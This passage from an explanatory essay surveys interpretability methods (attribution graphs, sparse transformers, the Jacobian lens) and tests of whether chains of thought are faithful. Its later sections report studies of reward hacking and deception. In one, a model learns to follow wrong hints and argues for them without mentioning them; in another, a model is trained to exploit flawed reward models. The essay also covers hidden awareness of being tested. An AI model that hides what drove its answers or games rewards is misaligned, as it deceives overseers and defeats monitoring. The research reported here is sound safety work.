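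A further experiment replaced three parts of a computation one at a time. The model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Replacing the "antonym" latents with "synonym" latents made it give a synonym in the right language, even though the replacements came from an English prompt. Replacing the "small" latents with "hot" latents made it give the opposite of "hot", also in the right language. Replacing the language latents changed only the language. This is good evidence of composition, because each part kept its meaning when combined with different versions of the others. However, the "synonym" latents had to be set to about six times their normal strength, and the "antonym" latents acted partly by changing attention, which the graph cannot show.

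### Planning a rhyme

In another experiment, the model continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that predicts one token at a time could instead write most of the line before computing a rhyme.

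In the couplet about the carrot, suppressing the "rabbit" latent at the line break made the model end the second line with "habit" and change the words leading up to it. The intervention worked only at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, activating latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end in the chosen word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, activating the "green" latent produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

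So these latents affect what the model writes several tokens later, as a plan would. The researchers found them in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack latents for some of the planned words.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 and found parallel paths that work at different levels of precision. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another adds only the last digits to get the final digit, 5. Together, they give 95.

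The last-digit path depends on latents that work like entries in a table, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". This intermediate step is needed because detecting sums in general takes more than one step. Suppose a latent had to detect that two numbers add up to 5 by giving each number a score and adding the scores. Its readouts for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would have the same total as its readouts for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four scores. If the latent responds to both correct sums, it must also respond to at least one wrong one.

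When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the latents for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic. The two paths are separate enough to disturb independently, but the graph does not predict every result.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 and 9" latent is also active outside arithmetic problems. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the latent was active just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the latent with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The model apparently reuses part of its addition method even when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum.

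### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are selected successes, and even in these the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does on each prompt. The published cases show that the mechanisms they describe exist in one model, but not how common those mechanisms are.

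The best measure of how well a transcoder stands in for the original model comes from a smaller, 18-layer model. Without error terms, the version with transcoders predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than a test on ordinary text. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

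The graphs also predict the effects of interventions fairly well over short distances. On 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the version with error terms, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The changes differed more after further layers, so long paths need more checking than short ones.

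Graphs built with attention frozen can't show why the model attends to one part of the prompt rather than another. For example, the model answered "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show why the model attended to that option. Binding often depends on attention, so these graphs will miss much of it.

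Latents can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Grouping latents by hand avoids this problem but gives the researchers some freedom to make the graph fit a simple story. They partly guard against this by choosing groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions.

Other researchers can now test the method on models outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building these graphs on openly available models. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

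### When the second step comes too late

Earlier studies had looked for silent two-step reasoning with other methods. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that models recall the intermediate fact and use it, but not in every case. Lindsey and colleagues note that this fits the Dallas example, where a two-step path and a shortcut operate together.

Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) studied why models get some two-hop questions wrong even when they answer each step correctly on its own. One reason is that the second step may come too late. If a model identifies the spider in layer 20, but the MLPs that recall numbers of legs are in layers 10 to 15, those MLPs have already run and can't use the result. Giving earlier layers access to information from later ones can help, as can writing out the word "spider".

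A model can have both facts, and even the right intermediate feature, without being able to combine them, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the feature is missing. The next section covers the Jacobian lens, a newer method that provides evidence about intermediate steps that a model doesn't write out.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a messier picture than the two-branch algorithm that the addition graph could suggest. The study covered four openly available models, including Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". The paper argues that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each apply to some inputs and make certain answers more likely. On this account, the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise every answer.

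Patching first showed which attention heads and MLPs matter for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. With everything else held at its average activation, these parts recovered 96% of the model's performance, measured by the correct answer's score on problems the full model gets right. The middle and late MLPs needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

One of these neurons responds to subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of just one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, so no single neuron has to determine the answer. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the most important neurons as implementing at least one such heuristic. That figure depends partly on their categories, which they chose after inspecting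 neurons by hand, and on their rule that a neuron's strongest inputs only had to overlap with a category by more than 60%.

Ameisen and colleagues found similar heuristics in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but these were connected. Simple properties of the inputs feed into table entries, which feed into increasingly precise properties of the sum. They therefore call the mechanism a "graph of heuristics".

### Is a collection of heuristics compositional?

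Heuristics can combine compositionally. "Near 92" and "ends in 5" each describe part of the answer, and together they determine it. The journal citation also shows that a heuristic can keep its function in an unfamiliar setting. But a collection of heuristics may lack generality. If each rule covers only certain inputs, the model may fail on a combination that no rule covers, even if it handles similar ones well.

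School arithmetic also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums. The method is a general algorithm because it applies the same table and carrying rule to every column, however long the numbers are. Claude 3.5 Haiku has something like the table, but it seems to get the tens digit by estimating the sum instead of by carrying.

Some experiments could help tell a general algorithm from a collection of narrow rules:

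- **Removing one part.** If all problems share a step, removing it should damage all of them. Removing a narrow rule should mainly damage the problems it covers.
- **Holding out combinations.** A general procedure should work on pairs of numbers that never occurred together in training. A collection of rules should fail wherever the training data left a gap.
- **Using longer numbers.** A procedure that repeats for each column should extend to more columns, while a fixed set of ranges and table entries should not.

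None of these is decisive alone. A model may have backup copies of a general algorithm, so removing one copy has little effect, and a large enough collection of rules may have no visible gaps. Researchers also rarely know which combinations occurred in a language model's training data.

A long list of heuristics may partly reflect the method used to find them, because the choice of units affects how a computation appears. A curve for the number of characters in a line can look like ten separate latents, and a smooth representation of numbers, such as the helix described earlier, could likewise look like many rules for different ranges. Ameisen and colleagues regard their account as complementary to the helix, and suspect that some of their less important latents are artefacts of periodic representations.

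### Models trained to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers have tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how models are trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

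The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

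The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit shows why the head attends to the opening mark, which an attribution graph leaves out.

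Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat, and it did. The original tasks had not revealed this failure, so predicting it is better evidence that the researchers understood the model than reproducing its correct answers would be.

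These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to be as efficient. The researchers could not yet scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The circuits they explained in detail were among the simplest, and for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

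Some evidence indicates that the findings also apply to dense models. Long nested lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons in Python code had a weaker effect.

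These transfers show that a dense model has directions that correspond to some of the sparse model's parts, but they do not show that it connects them through an equally small circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time in sparse models, but not in the dense models it tested. Training can therefore produce a network whose steps a person can follow from weight to weight, but ordinary training does not seem to do so.

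## Reading intermediate concepts with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens works on an ordinary model without extra training, whereas sparse models have to be trained to have readable circuits and attribution graphs require a separately trained transcoder. For a given activation, the lens lists the words the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. These lists often include concepts the model uses but never writes, such as "spider" in the question about the animal that spins webs. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

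### From a small change to a list of words

If one number in the residual stream rose slightly at a middle layer, each number in the final layer would change by some amount. A Jacobian is the matrix of these amounts, per unit of change. The researchers compute Jacobians for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and take the average:

Jᵢ = average of ∂r_final(t′) / ∂rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the residual stream after layer i at position t, and r_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all the texts and all such pairs of positions. In practice the researchers stop one layer short of the end, because including the last layer can make the results noisier.

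To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the last steps of the model itself:

scores = U · norm(Jᵢrᵢ)

U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before it. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider". At a middle layer, raising the first number by 0.1 changes the final vector by (0.05, 0.08) in one text and by (−0.05, 0.12) in another. The average change is (0, 0.1), so each unit of the first number at this layer adds, on average, one unit to the final "spider" score. Ignoring the rescaling, the lens therefore gives an activation of (3, 0) a score of 3 for "spider" and 0 for "web".

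The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. In the question about webs, strengthening the "spider" representation makes "8" more likely. Few other texts ask about legs, so this effect should mostly disappear from the average, while the representation's effect on the model's tendency to say "spider" remains.

### Two older lenses

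The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, as if Jᵢ were the identity. In the toy example, it would give "web" a score of 3 and miss the spider. The lens works well in late layers, where activations are already close to their final form, but less well in earlier ones.

The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but each matrix is trained to predict the model's final output, so the lens tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate concepts. On a two-hop question with the unstated intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens shows "red" as its top word from 38% of the way through the model onwards.

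The researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two did on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. The researchers don't consider this a defect, because a lens that predicts the output can obscure the steps leading to it.

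Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the paper publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later positions. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", for example, it immediately retrieves the concept of basketball, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In the paper's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens that consider only the current position did little better than the logit lens.

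### The J-space

Multiplying U by Jᵢ gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. These directions form a dictionary, like an SAE's, except that each entry is already labeled with its token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough of these directions can produce practically any activation. Describing an activation as a sum of token directions therefore means little unless the number of directions is limited.

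The researchers define the J-space as all the activations that are sums of at most k word directions, each with a positive or zero strength. They usually set k to 25 or less, because about 25 directions are meaningfully active at a typical position. The three directions in a plane from the second section show why the limit matters. With k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays and leaves out most points in the plane, but with k = 2 it covers the whole plane.

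The J-space part of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to that activation. The researchers approximate this point with a step-by-step search. The rest of the activation is what a few words cannot capture. The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Swapping spider for ant

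To test whether a model uses the words in a readout, the researchers swap two of them. At every token position, they measure how much of each word's direction the activation contains and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", the swap subtracts 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 units of "ant".

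Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the question about webs from 8 to 6, which meets the requirement set out in the first section. Across 50 two-hop prompts, with a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Unlike the directions that DAS learns, the word directions are not trained on the task, so fitting the task cannot explain why the swaps succeeded.

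Swaps also worked on less factual intermediates. After a first line that ended in "night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed this to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the word before it. In another experiment, the model chose between A and B given the outcome of its last choice. The readout at the end of the prompt contained words like "repeat" or "switch", and exchanging the readout's contents between the two situations reversed the choice.

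A swap could succeed only because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also swaps in some "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swapping the intermediate concept started to work earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use the concept "spider" before it has computed the "8".

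### A small part with most of the effect

These swaps show that word directions can change an answer, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, the researchers built a probe for each intermediate from average activations, without using the lens. They then split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance. The table shows how often each swap produced the predicted answer on 90 two-hop prompts.

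| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The small part has most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mainly because later layers use it to write the new concept back into the J-space.

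We expect the J-space to affect what a model *says*, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changed its reply, but this is close to what the lens already measures. The two-hop result is more informative because nothing in the method links the direction for "ant" to the word "6", so some later step has to look up the number of legs.

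### One concept, many questions

If the J-space holds reusable parts, a single swap should work however the model is about to use the concept. The researchers tested this with prompts about the capital, language or continent of France. The same swap from France to China made the model give China's capital, language and continent.

The researchers repeated this with four questions for each of four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 country trials but in none of the number-word trials. The evidence for composition is strong for countries and weak for the other categories. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The number-word swaps may have failed because the model calculates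 outside the J-space, or because its representation of small numbers doesn't match the directions for the corresponding words.

Another experiment used larger numbers and got better results. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token, 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed about 8% later, and 49 came only in the final layers. The researchers then changed each value using the difference between average activations for two values, a vector computed without the lens. Each change worked only around the depth where the lens had shown that value.

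Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show how the model uses these values. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A number's effect therefore depends on its role in the calculation, as it would in an algorithm with named variables. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

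### What does not pass through the J-space

In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage without naming its language and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

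The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task, including those where swapping it had no effect. Therefore, a word's presence in a readout does not show that the model is using the concept for its current task, and neither does a successful probe.

A model can also use a concept that does not appear in the readouts. An earlier section described how a model counts characters to decide where to break a line. When the model continued a passage with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed "F" to "S". The model had the count in all these cases, but it used the J-space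 only when it had to report the count or do something unusual with it.

The researchers call processing that bypasses the J-space "automatic" and processing that needs it "flexible". They acknowledge that they can't predict which kind a new task will involve, so for now the distinction describes the results more than it explains them.

### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word that the unmodified model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect the model's reasoning and not just its choice of words. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the model's top prediction usually stayed the same.

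The damage varied widely across 14 tasks. Performance barely dropped on judging sentiment, picking the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. It fell well below that of the undamaged Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions and sonnets.

The tasks the model could still do well mostly require choosing an option or copying a phrase, while those it did worse on require producing new text. The form of the answer may therefore explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because the damaged model still wrote fluently and lost much less accuracy on maths problems when it wrote out its working.

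On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the ablation did much more damage when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its steps. Without written steps, an intermediate result has to stay in the residual stream until a later layer uses it, and the ablation may remove it before then. Written results re-enter the model as input, so the ablation can disrupt the current step but cannot erase results already written. Writing therefore replaces some of the internal storage, at least in the damaged model. An undamaged model might not need all of the written steps.

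### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say should also change its silent reasoning. The researchers tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted records of the model working on tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on ethical principles. They trained it only on these reflections, not on its behaviour in the tasks.

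In later tests, the model behaved more honestly even though nobody asked it to reflect. On tasks where an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on the work, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words like "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its readouts. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score. On a second test, about hidden deceptive instructions, removing the directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement.

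The ablation is good evidence that the new word directions contributed to the change. Nanda finds the experiment less useful as support for the paper's main claims, because other theories of how language models work could also have motivated it.

### Single words without grammar

The Jacobian lens can only name concepts that are single tokens. It shows "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. The researchers therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. They averaged activations from passages that stop just before a given word, then adjusted the averages to separate that word from the others. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with this lens changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. The same swap failed when it used the directions for the first fragment of each name. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes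 shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

The lens also produces a list of words without grammar, so a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not indicate how these concepts relate to each other, which is the binding problem again. The researchers acknowledge that the model may organise the concepts in ways the lens can't show.

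The J-space also accounts for only a small part of an activation, at most 10% of the variance after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. The two-hop results show that this small part can matter a great deal, but most of the model's representations, including much of its grammar and bookkeeping, are outside it. In roughly the first third of the layers, readouts are mostly noise, either because the model has not yet formed concepts it could put into words or because the average Jacobian is a poor guide so far from the output. Some readouts in later layers also make no sense, and the researchers do not know how common these are.

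The lens can reveal some hidden problems, but these gaps limit what an overseer can conclude from it. Other researchers had secretly trained one model to get high scores from flawed reward models (the systems that score answers during training). The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on questions like "What is 17 times 23?", but never appeared in those of a comparison model without that training. The lens can also reveal a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, which a later section discusses. But a readout without warning signs does not show that a model is safe, because a harmful habit could become automatic and bypass the J-space.

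Nanda expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour but less useful for confirming them. He also expects it to produce many false positives. He points out that it finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the model computes them.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. He reports that he and two colleagues replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They built the lens from only 25 texts, which is probably enough, since Anthropic found that 10 worked almost as well as 1,000.

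The detailed results were more mixed. The experiments on multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

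That last result matters because the order of the two effects was Anthropic's main argument against the idea that intermediates and answers simply overlap. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things, a model can combine it with "capital city" and reach Paris without first identifying the country. His suspicion is reasonable, but it also means the replication doesn't confirm two-step reasoning in Qwen. For now, the lens's best evidence for step-by-step calculation and planned rhymes comes from Claude models.

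Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". In a new result from the Qwen experiments, these tokens appeared in readouts on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering against them made the model more likely to miss a joke. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" by praising the nutritional value of eggs instead of recognising the pun. These tokens may represent a step the model is about to carry out, not just a concept, though Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

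In an informal test on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. The test used 60 prompts and a lens built from 30 texts, and using 150 texts for the small model did not help. Anthropic also found the Jacobian lens weakest at predicting the next token, so this result alone is weak evidence about its ability to find intermediates. But it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The test did not include finding unstated intermediates or swapping concepts, so it does not show whether models this small have a usable J-space.

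## What makes a written chain of thought faithful

Unlike a readout from the Jacobian lens, a chain of thought consists of ordinary sentences, but nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the answer. Researchers hold such texts to three different standards and often call all of them "faithfulness":

- Causal dependence: the answer would change if the text did.
- Completeness: the text names whatever moved the model to its answer.
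- Monitorability: a reader can use the text to predict or detect how the model behaves.

In the narrow sense, a chain of thought is faithful if it is complete. A text could meet all three criteria and still leave out nearly everything that happened in the activations, because none of them requires it to describe the network's internals.

The standards come apart in an example that extends one from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Suppose a model receives a maths problem that is too hard for it, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It answers 23 in each of these cases:

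| What the model writes | Dependence | Completeness | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The clue works out to 23", after it has already settled on 23 | No | Yes | Yes |
| An invented proof that ends in 23, from which it copies its answer | Yes | No | No |
| "In a dream I had to multiply 8 by 2, which is 16. Adding 7 gives 23", when it needed to write down the 16 | Yes | No | Yes |

Monitorability here means that a reader can tell whether the model used the clue. When the model says the calculation came from a dream, it is lying about the source, but the calculation plainly has nothing to do with the maths problem, so a reader can still tell. The invented proof is the worrying case because it looks like honest work and the answer does follow from it.

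### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues set out the classic tests of whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer from what was left, inserted a mistake, or reworded the text. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the text, the model didn't need that half. Rewording tests whether the exact phrasing matters, as it might if the phrasing carried information that a reader would miss. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the study as evidence that chains of thought may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

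Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, combined two of these tests. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model, had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. An altered step might contain a 7 in place of a 2, or a confident claim that a wrong option is right. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

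| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (harder reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had altered numbers only in the school maths problems, so they also altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic task, where 64.5% of the answers were wrong. They attribute nearly all of the variation to task difficulty. But the kind of change also seems to matter, because verbal changes to the same arithmetic task produced wrong answers at most 24.2% of the time.

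Jia and Mu's conclusion that the text is "decorative" on easy tasks goes further than their test supports. The model keeps writing after the altered step, so it can work out the right number again and use that. The 3.9% is evidence that one bad step in a school maths problem rarely decides the answer, but not that the model could have managed without writing anything. A model that notices and corrects the mistake has also used the text, and the researchers had trouble distinguishing this from ignoring the mistake. The share of texts classified as silently ignoring the altered step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions they gave to the language model that judged the texts. Those instructions did not affect the count of wrong answers.

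Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on a written step by making the model unlearn the knowledge behind that step, such as the fact that spiders have eight legs, and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares this approach with tests that edit the text and finds that the two are related but asymmetric. It also warns that training a model to score better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its score on another.

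### Planting a hint

Completeness is harder to test, because researchers have to know what influenced the model's answer before they can check whether the text mentions it. They usually solve this by introducing the influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it.

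In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied the idea to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

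| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them | DeepSeek R1 mentioned them |
|---|---|---|
| All types, on average | 25% | 39% |
| The group that includes unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Chains of thought that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned them, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The rates vary a lot by type of hint. METR notes that Anthropic reported 60% for hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with someone and 0% for hints that appear to leak the code that marks the answers. METR found that the rates were sensitive to details of how the prompts presented the hints. The rates are therefore a poor basis for claims such as that a model is honest about flattery but not about cheating.

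Anthropic also tested whether Claude's written reasoning would become more complete if it was trained on difficult maths and coding problems and rewarded only for correct results. The researchers reasoned that a model that relies more on its written reasoning might also mention more of what influences it. Completeness rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. With further training it levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on the science questions of GPQA.

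In another experiment, training rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, a form of reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). The model learned to follow the hint on over 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Often it argued for the wrong answer instead, as with the invented proof in the earlier example. In one published case, the model reasoned its way to the right answer and then abruptly switched to the wrong one without giving a reason, which might make a careful reader suspicious.

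### Working out a faithfulness score

A raw count of mentions can mislead, because models sometimes change their answers without any hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and every hint points to an option the model did not choose the first time. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option 300 times, switches to one of the other two options 100 times, and keeps its original answer 600 times. It writes that it relied on the hint in 60 of the 300 switches to the hinted option, so the raw score is 20%.

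The model switched to each of the two remaining options 50 times although no hint pointed to them, so it would presumably have switched to the hinted option about 50 times without the hint. That leaves 250 switches due to the hint, and the corrected score is 60/250, or 24%.

Anthropic's correction also assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. This is doubtful when the hint is correct, because a model that gets a question wrong will often get it right on a second attempt. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 GPQA questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and got 16 of those (about 31%) right the second time. If 150 of the 300 switches in the invented example would have happened without the hint, only the other 150 would be due to it, and the score would be 40% instead of 24%.

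The score excludes the 600 unchanged answers. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* argues for including them. In its tests, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many didn't mention the cue in those cases either. But a cue that made no difference isn't part of what determined the answer, so leaving it out doesn't make the explanation incomplete. The omission may still matter to an overseer who wants to know what the model noticed.

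### Thirty newer models

Anthropic's more recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) said hint tests were no longer workable because its newer models had mostly stopped following hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication carried out largely by an automated research system at Redwood Research, disputes this. All thirty models in the replication, including ten from Anthropic, still followed hints to some extent, though less often when the hint was wrong.

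All thirty were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from chance switching, as the median fell to 19 points when the replication dropped every question that a model sometimes got right without a hint. Part of the rest may reflect what counts as relying on a hint. When the hint is correct, a model can usually find a sound argument for the answer, so it is unclear whether the hint or the argument led the model to choose it.

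The replication did not reproduce the results for DeepSeek R1. R1 followed wrong hints much less often than in Anthropic's study and seemed to acknowledge the hints it followed much more often. The choice of judge explains part of the difference in acknowledgment, since Claude 3 Opus rated R1 much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did on the same texts. Without an independent standard, nobody can say which judge is right. For several of the newest models, researchers outside the companies can read only a summary of the chain of thought, which may omit a mention of the hint that was in the original. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used and what kind of text was judged.

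### Can an incomplete text still be useful?

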